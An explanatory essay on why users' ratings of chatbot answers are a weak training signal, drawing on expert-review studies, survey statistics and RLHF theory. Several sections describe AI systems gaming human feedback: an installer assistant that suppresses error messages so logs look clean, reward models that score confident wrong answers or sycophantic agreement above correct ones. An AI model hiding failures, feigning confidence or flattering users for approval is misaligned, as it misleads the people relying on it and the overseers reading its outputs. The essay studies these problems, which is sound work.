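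The experiment also does not measure correctness, though the specialists' comments show that they were often thinking about errors. A psychologist called one answer "harmful, bad" because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. But on which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians only 56%, so much of the disagreement in mental health was probably about something other than accuracy. Specialists in both fields liked short, clear answers that would not overwhelm a client, while GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer.

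### People who could check but don't

People who know enough to find an error may not look for it. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues had ten scientists question an AI system about papers the scientists had written. Few people could be better qualified to rate the answers. The scientists compared the answers with the papers and caught many omissions and misreadings, but only one of the ten systematically checked whether the citations were correct. Some of the others found bad citations by accident.

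The researchers then gave the scientists a list of 34 questions about possible errors. The list appeared to help them find fabricated citations and other problems they had overlooked, but they found it tiring to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think the scientists hadn't checked the citations partly because checking is laborious and partly because they didn't know that models often invent them. If so, even these scientists missed errors partly because they lacked knowledge about how chatbots fail, rather than about the subject.

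*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 professionals, paid $70 an hour, judged GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test that needed no specialist knowledge. The researchers had changed the final conclusion of seven answers but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could see that the two didn't fit. Participants caught an estimated 25% to 54% of these errors, depending on the length of the answer. When the answers were short, they accepted about three quarters of the wrong ones and a slightly smaller share of the right ones. Some participants may have found the logic hard, so these results don't measure effort alone.

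Other recent figures also suggest that experts miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. *One note in three* (2026), a paper on software that writes up medical consultations, cites a vendor's preprint. In that preprint, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the reviewer was right, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes, but the vendor has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

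This makes it harder for experts to correct the ratings of everyone else. In the calculation based on the Copilot data, which assumed that only 10% of experts would approve of a wrong answer, experts had to rate about ten times as often as other users to make half of the answer's ratings unfavourable. If 40% of experts approve, because they skip the check or miss the error, they have to rate about forty times as often as other users.

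*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Nine experiments found the bias and four did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks like those they do at work, and the bias was much weaker in the other experiments of that kind. Many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the bias came from a lack of incentive to check. But experts doing familiar work also have more knowledge, so the comparison can't separate the effect of incentive from the effect of knowledge.

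It's unclear whether real users notice more or fewer errors than participants in experiments. Someone taking warfarin has much more at stake than a Prolific worker who is imagining being a patient. But the experimenters asked participants to consider whether each answer was correct, whereas users who rate a chat with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down get no such prompt.

### Length, confidence and citations

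People who can't or don't check an answer's content have to judge it by other features. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the models' explanations. The explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and they came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

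Participants trusted confident answers more than hesitant ones, which is reasonable if the wording reflects how likely an answer is to be correct. They also trusted longer explanations more, but there was no sign that reading more improved their judgment. On the measure where guessing scores 50%, people who read long explanations scored 54%, and people who saw only the answer and the statement of confidence scored 57%. That difference could easily be chance.

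In this experiment the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To see what would happen if the two matched, the researchers kept only the judgments where they did so by chance, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. In this subset, people told right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the ordinary explanations. Their own answers did not become more accurate, presumably because a warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

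Honest wording of this kind could well protect the warfarin user, but ratings of such answers would be less useful as training data. The participants knew no more about the subject than before, and their judgments improved because the wording conveyed the model's own confidence. A developer who collected these ratings would partly be collecting an estimate that the model could have supplied directly.

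The best evidence on citations comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a site where users put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. They collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks and extended the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how an answer's features related to its chance of winning. Longer answers did better (a coefficient of 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209).

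For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had 0.273. So voters seem to have rewarded citations about equally whether or not they supported the text, as we'd expect if few people click on them. These are only correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits. To check that users weren't voting at random, the researchers had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time.

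Longer answers aren't always more persuasive. The coefficient for length was less than half as large when users wanted to look up a fact. GPT-4o's legal advice was shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but it was also harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. Friedman and colleagues found that people caught the most errors in answers of medium length, but they had only seven wrong answers across three lengths, so the result may reflect which questions were easy.

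Good writing can also make wrong answers more convincing. Among the physics students, ratings of an answer's language and accuracy were correlated, and on the medium-difficulty question the language ratings accounted for much of the difference in perceived accuracy. Seven of the 12 programmers said that ChatGPT's clear and thorough explanations helped convince them of wrong answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also concludes that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. It is hard to tell how much of this effect is separate from not knowing the answer, since someone who knows the right answer has little need to judge a response by its prose.

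### Better models and rarer errors

Most of these experiments used models that are now obsolete. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 made mistakes that current models would not, some of them easy to spot. Most of the newer experiments avoid this problem by planting errors, such as a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning above it, but strong models don't usually make that kind of mistake. A good model makes fewer obvious errors, so the ones that remain are probably harder to see. Wen and colleagues found that training can also directly make errors harder for people to detect.

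People may also stop looking for errors when errors become rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that better accuracy can make AI output more expensive to verify, because human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes older automation research in which people with very reliable but imperfect aids missed 55% of the events the aids failed to flag, and did worse than people with no aid.

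These people were monitoring machines, though, not reading answers to questions they had asked. In the closest recent test, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked AI-written summaries of companies' accounts and could look up the original figures line by line. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it looked up more lines if errors were common and fewer if they were rare. The paper states that this is not direct evidence about people. There seems to be no recent experiment that varies how often a chatbot is wrong and measures what share of the errors its users catch.

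Even if people become less vigilant as a model improves, they can still end up with fewer false beliefs. Suppose a model goes from 20% wrong answers to 2%, and its users go from catching 40% of the errors to 20%. The share of answers with unnoticed errors falls from 12% to 1.6%. But users are less likely to complain about each remaining error, so the developer is less likely to find it from the ratings.

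## What does survey statistics say about such ratings?

Pollsters, like chatbot companies, get no reply from many of the people they ask, and some of those who do reply know little about the subject. Survey researchers have a standard way to classify the resulting errors, and they can also calculate how much error to expect from missing replies.

### Coverage, non-response and measurement

Salganik, in *The total survey error framework*, divides the sources of error into problems of representation (whom a researcher talks to) and problems of measurement (what the researcher learns from them). Doing one well doesn't make up for doing the other badly, so even a perfect sample gives a bad estimate if the question is bad.

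In *TED-On*, Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) apply this framework to likes and other traces people leave online. Representation errors include coverage error, which arises when part of the target population has no chance of being in the data, and non-response error, which arises when people have the chance to answer but don't. Measurement errors also include processing error, which arises when someone codes or cleans the answers.

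| Source of error | In a telephone survey | In users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | People without phones | People who know the answer and never ask; most business accounts |
| Non-response | People who hang up | Users who read the answer and rate nothing |
| Measurement | People who misremember or guess | Users who approve of an answer they can't check |
| Processing | Clerks who miscode a reply | A model that overlooks complaints in chat logs |

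Selection bias includes both coverage bias and non-response bias. Sampling error, the variation due to chance in a random sample, is negligible with millions of ratings.

Coverage depends on whose judgments the company wants. A company that wants to know what its users like can leave out people who never use a chatbot. If it wants to know which answers are correct, there is no natural population to sample, because averaging people's opinions doesn't establish a medical fact. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that collecting training labels is much like running a survey, but they leave open whether the population should be the people who use a model or the people it affects.

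Survey researchers can write a question to fit what they want to measure. Sen and colleagues point out that online traces are not answers to such a question, so researchers may misread them. A thumbs-up button usually has no question attached, and users could take it to mean "this was useful" or "this is true". The number of ratings may also exceed the number of people who gave them, since one user can rate hundreds of answers.

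Eckman and colleagues describe four steps in answering a survey question: understanding it, searching memory for relevant information, combining that information into a judgment, and fitting the judgment to the available options. The warfarin user could have trouble with all four. They may not know whether to rate helpfulness or accuracy. They remember nothing about how ibuprofen affects bleeding, so they judge the reply by how clear and friendly it is. They then have to choose between two buttons, neither of which means "don't know".

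Rating a chatbot's answer also resembles correcting a form that someone else has filled in. When surveys remind people of their previous answers, they tend to say those answers still apply. Labelers who see a suggested label can show the same automation bias as experts who check a machine's advice.

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, brought many of these ideas to RLHF. They noted that researchers often tested new methods on simulated raters, who are always quick, consistent and reliable. Real raters get tired, tend to agree with whatever they are shown, misunderstand the task and differ in expertise. In one of their examples, raters watched a system on flat video and couldn't judge depth, so the reward model failed to capture the intended behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a system can learn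 to exploit a blind spot like this, which hiring more people to watch the same video would not have removed.

A "don't know" button might help a little. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than 3% of labelers used one, and the labels were about the same overall. In another project, labelers marked more cases as uncertain in the kinds of text that the model also handled poorly, so the marks were informative. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work suggesting that noise falls when raters can decline comparisons they can't judge. But these options only record doubts that people have, and the warfarin user may have none.

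### From the public to the people who rate

To see how these errors combine, suppose that checkers approve of 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while everyone else approves of 80% of both. If checkers make up a share $c$ of the people rating, the approval rates are

$$\text{right answers: } 0.8+0.1c \qquad\qquad \text{wrong answers: } 0.8-0.7c$$

and the gap between them is $0.8c$. Everything the ratings reveal about correctness comes from the checkers.

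If 30% of the public could check answers on some subject, perhaps only 10% of the people who ask about it could, because people who can check an answer often don't need to ask. If that 10% rate answers three times as often as other askers, they give 30 ratings for every 90 from people who can't check, or 25% of the ratings.

| Whose judgments? | Checkers | Approve right answers | Approve wrong answers | Gap |
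|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 30% | 83% | 59% | 24 points |
| Everyone who asks | 10% | 81% | 73% | 8 points |
| Askers who choose to rate | 25% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 20 points |

In this example, the ratings lose two thirds of their signal because of which people ask, and regain much of it because of which of those people leave a rating. The company is better off with these unrepresentative ratings than with a rating from every user. Approval of right answers hardly changes, so a company that looked only at the ratings of its right answers would notice neither effect.

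Differences in who chooses to rate could also make things worse. If checkers are busy professionals who rate a third as often as everyone else, they make up less than 4% of raters, and the gap falls below 3 points. It is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

The numbers assumed for checkers are also optimistic, since experts missed many errors in experiments. If checkers approve 40% of wrong answers rather than 10%, the gap between raters' approval of right and wrong answers falls from 20 points to 12.5. But people who can't properly check an answer may still have a slight sense of when it is wrong. If everyone except the checkers approved 86% of right answers and 78% of wrong ones, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants roughly did, the gap among askers would be about 15 points instead of 8.

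### Why ratings are missing

The checkers in this example change the approval rate because of who is missing from the ratings. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes missing data. Statisticians now sort missing data into three categories that come from this work, and van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains them with the example of a weighing scale.

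If the scale sometimes fails because its batteries run out, every measurement has the same chance of being lost, and the data are missing completely at random. This loses some information but introduces no bias. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the analyst knows which surface each object stood on, the data may be missing at random, because measurements on the same type of surface still have the same chance of being lost. If the scale fails more often with heavy objects, the data are missing not at random, and the average of the recorded weights will be too low.

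Deployment ratings are missing at random if, among users with the same recorded information, the chance that a rating is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. Suppose people on phones rate less often than people on laptops. If the company records the device, and phone users who rate feel the same as phone users who don't, it can correct for the difference. If annoyed users are more likely to rate than contented users on the same device, the ratings are missing not at random.

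The ratings in the three-stage example are also missing not at random, even though nobody's opinion affects their decision to rate. Of 100 people who get a wrong answer, 27 would disapprove, including nine checkers, and 73 would approve, including one checker. Since checkers rate three times as often, people who would disapprove are about 1.6 times as likely to rate as people who would approve. If the company knew who the checkers were, the ratings would be missing at random within each group, but it usually doesn't know this.

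Eckman and colleagues describe the same mechanism among paid labelers. A cyclist who resents cars parked in bike lanes may be more willing to label photos of possible violations and more likely to see violations in them. Chatbot users' knowledge of a subject can affect whether they ask about it, whether they rate the answer, and whether their rating is correct.

### Songs and films

The clearest evidence that people's opinion of an item affects whether they rate it comes from music. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) analysed survey answers from 5,400 listeners to LaunchCast, a Yahoo radio service with a five-point rating scale. All had already rated at least ten songs. 94% said they rated songs "very often" if they loved them and 78% if they hated them, but only 37% if they felt neutral. About 65% said that their opinion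 of a song affected whether they rated it.

The researchers then gave each person ten songs picked at random and asked them to rate every one. High ratings were far rarer than among the ratings the same people had given in normal use. This was partly because listeners could normally steer their station towards music they liked, so they heard fewer songs they would have rated badly. Inconsistent rating probably explains little of the difference, because in about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both in normal use and in the study, and the two ratings agreed well.

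Three collections of film ratings, EachMovie, MovieLens and Netflix, also contain many more high ratings than the random sample of songs. People mostly watch films they expect to enjoy, though films and songs may differ in other ways. Reviews in online shops probably have similar gaps, since buyers without strong feelings about a product have little reason to review it. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, explain that if low ratings are more likely to be missing, a system that learns from the data will predict ratings that are too high. They got better predictions for randomly chosen songs by modelling how ratings go missing.

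A music service wants to know what people enjoy, so when someone gives a song five stars, there is no further fact about the song for them to get wrong. The service's main problem is therefore missing ratings. A chatbot has missing ratings too, but its users may also rate a wrong answer highly because they cannot check it.

### How a million ratings can be worth 40

Even a slight correlation between people's opinions and their willingness to respond can make estimates from a very large data set badly wrong. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error.

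Take all the answers a chatbot has given. Let $R=1$ if the user rated the answer and $R=0$ if not. Let $G=1$ if the user would approve of it and $G=0$ if not, whether or not they click anything. Write $f$ for the share of answers with a rating, which is the average of $R$. The approval rate among the rated answers is the average of $RG$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the approval rate among all answers gives

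$$\bar G_{\text{rated}}-\bar G_{\text{all}}=\frac{\overline{RG}-f\,\bar G_{\text{all}}}{f}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. With $\rho$ for the correlation between $R$ and $G$, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $G$, this becomes

$$\bar G_{\text{rated}}-\bar G_{\text{all}}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

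This is pure algebra and holds for any set of ratings, however users came to leave them. The error depends on how strongly leaving a rating correlates with approving of the answer, the share $f$ of answers that have a rating, and how much opinions vary. The number of ratings matters only through $f$, so a million ratings out of two million answers are much better than a million out of a billion.

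Suppose that users rate a million answers out of a billion, which is about the rate at which people reacted to responses on the Meta product. Then $f=0.001$ and the square root is about 31.6. If the true approval rate is 80%, $\sigma$ is 0.4, so a correlation of 0.005 produces an error of

$$0.005\times31.6\times0.4\approx0.063$$

The ratings would show about 86% approval instead of 80%. The usual formula for a random sample would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

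Meng also converts such errors into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. The typical error of a random sample of $n$ answers from a large population is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Setting this equal to the error above gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}=\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times\frac{1}{0.005^2}\approx40$$

So the company would estimate the approval rate better by picking 100 conversations at random and getting a reply from the user in each one. Meng compares random sampling to tasting well-stirred soup, where one spoonful is enough however big the pot is.

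A correlation of 0.005 is quite large when so few people respond. In this example, the correlation would be only 0.016 even if all the ratings came from satisfied users. At 0.005, satisfied users leave about 1.1 ratings per thousand answers and dissatisfied users about 0.7. A difference of that size would not be surprising, whichever group rated more often.

Using a large online survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, measure Trump's support about as accurately as a random sample of 400.

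*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey run through Facebook that asked people whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine. The survey got about 250,000 responses a week, but by May 2021 its estimate of uptake was 17 percentage points too high. In April its effective sample size was below 10. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post and given tablets if they had no internet access, came much closer to the official figures.

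These errors sometimes don't matter for training, because a reward model has to rank answers, not estimate exactly how many people approve of each. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones, whatever the answer, this halves the odds of approval for every answer. Every score then falls by $\log 2$, and the gaps between scores stay the same.

But the distortion often differs from case to case. In the three-stage example, when the answer is wrong, people who would disapprove are 1.6 times as likely to rate it as people who would approve. When the answer is right, they are only 0.9 times as likely. Comparisons were also unreliable in the vaccine surveys. Bradley and colleagues ranked the US states by vaccine uptake, once using the Facebook survey and once using official data. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.31 in March 2021, where 1 would be perfect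 agreement, but it had risen to 0.78 by May.

A company can't find $\rho$ from its ratings alone, because every rated answer has $R=1$. It needs outside information. Meng could use the election result, and Bradley and colleagues had official vaccination counts. A chatbot company would have to find out what the users who rated nothing thought of the answers they got.

### If every asker rated

Meng says the formula covers the whole error only if the recorded answers can be trusted. For example, someone who says they will vote for Clinton must really be inclined to do so. A thumbs up fails this condition if the company treats it as a judgment that the AI's answer is correct.

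For a company that wants to know about correctness, the error has two parts:

$$\text{raters' approval}-\text{truth}=(\text{raters' approval}-\text{all askers' approval})+(\text{all askers' approval}-\text{truth})$$

Meng's formula gives the first bracket, selection bias. The second bracket is measurement error and does not contain $f$. In the three-stage example, raters' approval rate for wrong answers is 62.5%, so if a right answer counts as 100 and a wrong one as 0, the error is 62.5 points. Selection contributes −10.5 points and measurement +73. Selection offsets part of the measurement error because the people who choose to rate are better judges than the people who ask.

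If the company persuaded every asker to rate every answer, $f$ would be 1, the square root in Meng's formula would be zero, and selection bias would disappear. Approval would be 81% for right answers and 73% for wrong ones, the rates among all askers, and more data would not change them. Weighting the ratings to match the population of askers would at best give the same two numbers.

Bradley and colleagues calculated their correlation from the total error of each survey, so it includes bias from any source, including people who gave false answers. A company could calculate a correlation the same way by comparing its ratings with experts' verdicts. It could then learn how far its ratings were from the truth, but not whether it needed different raters or a different way to judge answers.

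The example also assumes that people who can't check the answers approve of right and wrong ones equally often. If the wrong answers sounded more reassuring, and these people approved of 89% of them instead of 80%, the remaining 8-point gap would disappear.

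## What does a reward model learn from raters who cannot check?

If people who can't check an answer judge it partly by its tone, a reward model can learn to score confident wrong answers higher than right answers stated plainly. Suppose, as before, that checkers approve of 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and that everyone else approves of 80% of both. Suppose also that a confident tone raises everyone else's approval to 90% but doesn't affect checkers' ratings. The size of this effect is invented, but Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust confident answers more.

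| Answer | Checkers approve | Others approve | Total with 10% checkers | Total with 25% checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Confident and wrong | 10% | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| Plain and right | 90% | 80% | 81% | 82.5% |
| Plain and wrong | 10% | 80% | 73% | 62.5% |

If 10% of raters check the answers, the confident wrong answer gets $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9$, or 82%, and the plain right answer gets $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.8$, or 81%. A reward model that fits these ratings will score the wrong answer higher.

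The highest-rated answer is still the one that is both confident and right. Correct answers are rated 8 points higher than wrong ones, but confident answers are rated 9 points higher than hedged ones, and tone is usually easier to change than knowledge. A chatbot with no reliable information about warfarin and ibuprofen can still sound sure. A chatbot that gives the right answer with honest reservations also gets a lower rating than one that gives it confidently.

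If checkers make up a share $c$ of the raters, the plain right answer gets $0.8+0.1c$ and the confident wrong one gets $0.9-0.8c$. These are equal when

$$0.9c=0.1,\qquad c=\tfrac19\approx 11\%$$

The right answer wins only when checkers make up more than 11% of raters, and it wins easily at 25%. In the three-stage example, checkers were 10% of the people who asked but 25% of those who chose to rate. The company would therefore get the right ranking from its unrepresentative sample, but the wrong one if everyone who asked also rated.

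More generally, let $t$ be the extra approval that confidence gains among people who can't check, and $g$ the gap between checkers' approval of right and wrong answers. The break-even share is $t/(t+g)$. If checkers miss more errors and approve of 40% of wrong answers, it rises to about 17%. If instead confidence adds only 5 points of approval rather than 10, it falls to about 6%. More ratings from the same mix of people wouldn't change the ranking.

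The break-even share of checkers can be much higher when users choose between two answers side by side. Suppose checkers pick the right answer 90% of the time, while everyone else picks a confident wrong answer 70% of the time. If $c$ is the share of users who check, the right answer wins most comparisons only if $0.9c+0.3(1-c)>0.5$, so more than a third of users must check.

### An average over people who know and people who don't

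A reward model's input is a prompt and an answer, with no information about the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include differences in taste, lapses of reasoning, and instructions that varied between raters. A rater's ability to check the answer also fits the definition.

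With thumbs up and down, the reward model learns a simple average over the hidden context, as in the table above. For comparisons, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and there are $n$ possible answers, the Borda count of $a$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_b p(a,b)$$

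This is the average share of the vote that $a$ gets against the alternatives. Votes don't record how much is at stake. In an example from the paper, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on the preferences of its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Likewise, a pharmacist who knows that an answer could put someone in hospital gets one vote, the same as a user who slightly prefers the friendlier wording.

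Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But they found that, under mild conditions, ordinary training does rank answers correctly when the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. So people who click at random do little harm, except that the company needs more ratings. The ranking in the tone example goes wrong because the people who can't check share a preference for confident answers. Without that preference, even a few people who can check would be enough to put the right answer ahead.

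The wording of a prompt may partly reveal who is asking. A pharmacist might mention "NSAIDs" and "INR", while a patient asks about painkillers and a blood thinner. If technical prompts come mostly from users who can check the answers, a reward model could learn to favour accuracy after those prompts and reassurance after plain ones. This is speculative, but if it happened, the patients who most need correct answers would get less accurate ones.

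Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer in order to detect hidden context. They tested these models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful one in the other. The models had no information about which half a comparison came from. On prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the researchers' method cut this to 13% when they judged each answer by the bottom of its predicted range.

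A wide range might also flag the warfarin answer if a tenth of its raters objected strongly. But a joke that a tenth of raters disliked would produce a similar range, and the reward model would have no information about which group was right. If no checker had rated similar answers, the ratings would contain no disagreement to detect.

### Raters who see only part of what matters

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied raters who see only part of what an AI system does. They have to guess the rest, and they rate the behaviour by how good they believe it was. A system trained on their choices with RLHF will therefore maximise how good its behaviour looks to them.

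Write $J$ for the true average value of a system's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average value in the eyes of the raters. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the behaviour, counting zero when they don't, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=E^+-E^-$$

Suppose the behaviour that looks best to raters differs from the behaviour that is best. The one that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which means that raters overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first distortion deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and prove that at least one must occur. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same behaviour always looks the same to the rater.

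They illustrate both with an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log. In one case, the assistant can suppress error messages when it installs CUDA, a toolkit for graphics cards. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. A rater who isn't suspicious enough will prefer the clean log to one with an error, so training favours hiding errors.

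In the other case, a successful installation normally produces no message. A very suspicious rater takes this to mean the assistant did nothing. Training then favours a long log that proves the job was done, even though the rater would rather not read it. In simulations, the assistant switched between these behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

Chatbot users see all of an answer's text but don't see whether it is true, so the theory applies fairly well to them. A chatbot that leaves out its doubts about ibuprofen is like the assistant that hides errors, and one that pads a correct answer with needless reasoning and citations is like the assistant that writes the long log. Neither distortion requires an intention to deceive. The theory applies literally when a chatbot searches the web or runs programs out of the user's sight and then asks for a thumbs up.

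Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Users who knew that a chatbot sounds just as sure when it is wrong would give it no credit for sounding sure. Individual users can't realistically meet this standard, but it suggests that publishing error rates could make ratings slightly better.

A developer who knew what raters believe could sometimes undo the distortion. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where ordinary training had failed. The method found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It can fail when two outcomes look identical to the rater, because the ratings may then reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values. For example, most users can't tell whether "these are safe together" is true or false.

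### Do raters prefer agreement to correction?

Researchers have mostly studied these distortions through sycophancy, which is convenient to test because they can write a prompt containing a false belief and see whether raters prefer an answer that agrees with the belief.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true. For each misconception they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the false belief. To make the sycophantic answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

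The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, since a correction without an explanation is also less informative. The reward model usually scored explained corrections above sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

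Sharma and colleagues then showed crowd workers the sycophantic answers alongside the explained corrections. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The misconceptions were also somebody else's, which probably made it easier for the workers to choose the correction.

The reward model seems to have contained more information about truth than its ordinary scores reflected. When Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same reward model chose fewer sycophantic answers. For the hardest misconceptions, they also had the reward model choose the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. Without the request for truthful answers, its choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge.

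"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, using GPT-4 to label the answers for 23 features. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

### From a slight preference to a sycophantic chatbot

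Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference for agreement makes a chatbot more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the chance that the chatbot agrees with it before RLHF. Let $\Delta$ be the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. With light training, the chance of agreement changes by about

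$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the price of drifting from the original chatbot. So agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average. It hardly grows if the chatbot almost never agrees with the falsehood to begin with, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero.

The same formula applies to tone. Approval rates of 82% and 81% correspond to scores of about 1.52 and 1.45, a gap of 0.07. If a chatbot gives the two answers equally often before training and $\beta$ is 0.1, it will give the confident wrong answer about two thirds of the time after training.

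If the Bradley-Terry formula correctly describes raters' choices, $\Delta$ is the average log odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose a chatbot has ten equally likely ways of agreeing, and nine of them beat the correction 60% of the time, for log odds of 0.41 each. The tenth is absurd and loses 99% of the time, for log odds of −4.6. The average is slightly below zero, so very light training makes agreement a little rarer. Heavier training removes the absurd answer, keeps the other nine, and makes agreement more common.

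Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had an ordinary chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

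*One Bias After Another* (2026) retested five reward models on questions they had got right, this time with a user suggesting a wrong answer. On MMLU, they switched to the user's answer 22% to 55% of the time, depending on the model.

### Rating answers to one's own questions

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. A rater who shares a misconception in the prompt will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it, and the person who wrote the prompt is the most likely to share it. They don't test this, but it matters a great deal for deployment feedback, because users nearly always rate answers to their own prompts.

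In the closest experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved. They rated the endorsing chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Nobody established who had been right in these disputes, so some of the endorsement may have been deserved.

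In two further experiments, about 1,600 people imagined being in a dispute in which a crowd had judged them to be in the wrong, and they also preferred the endorsing answers by at least as much. These results don't support the conjecture, although reading one reply about an invented dispute differs in many ways from having a conversation about a real one. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair", so some of them probably thought the endorsement was an independent judgment.

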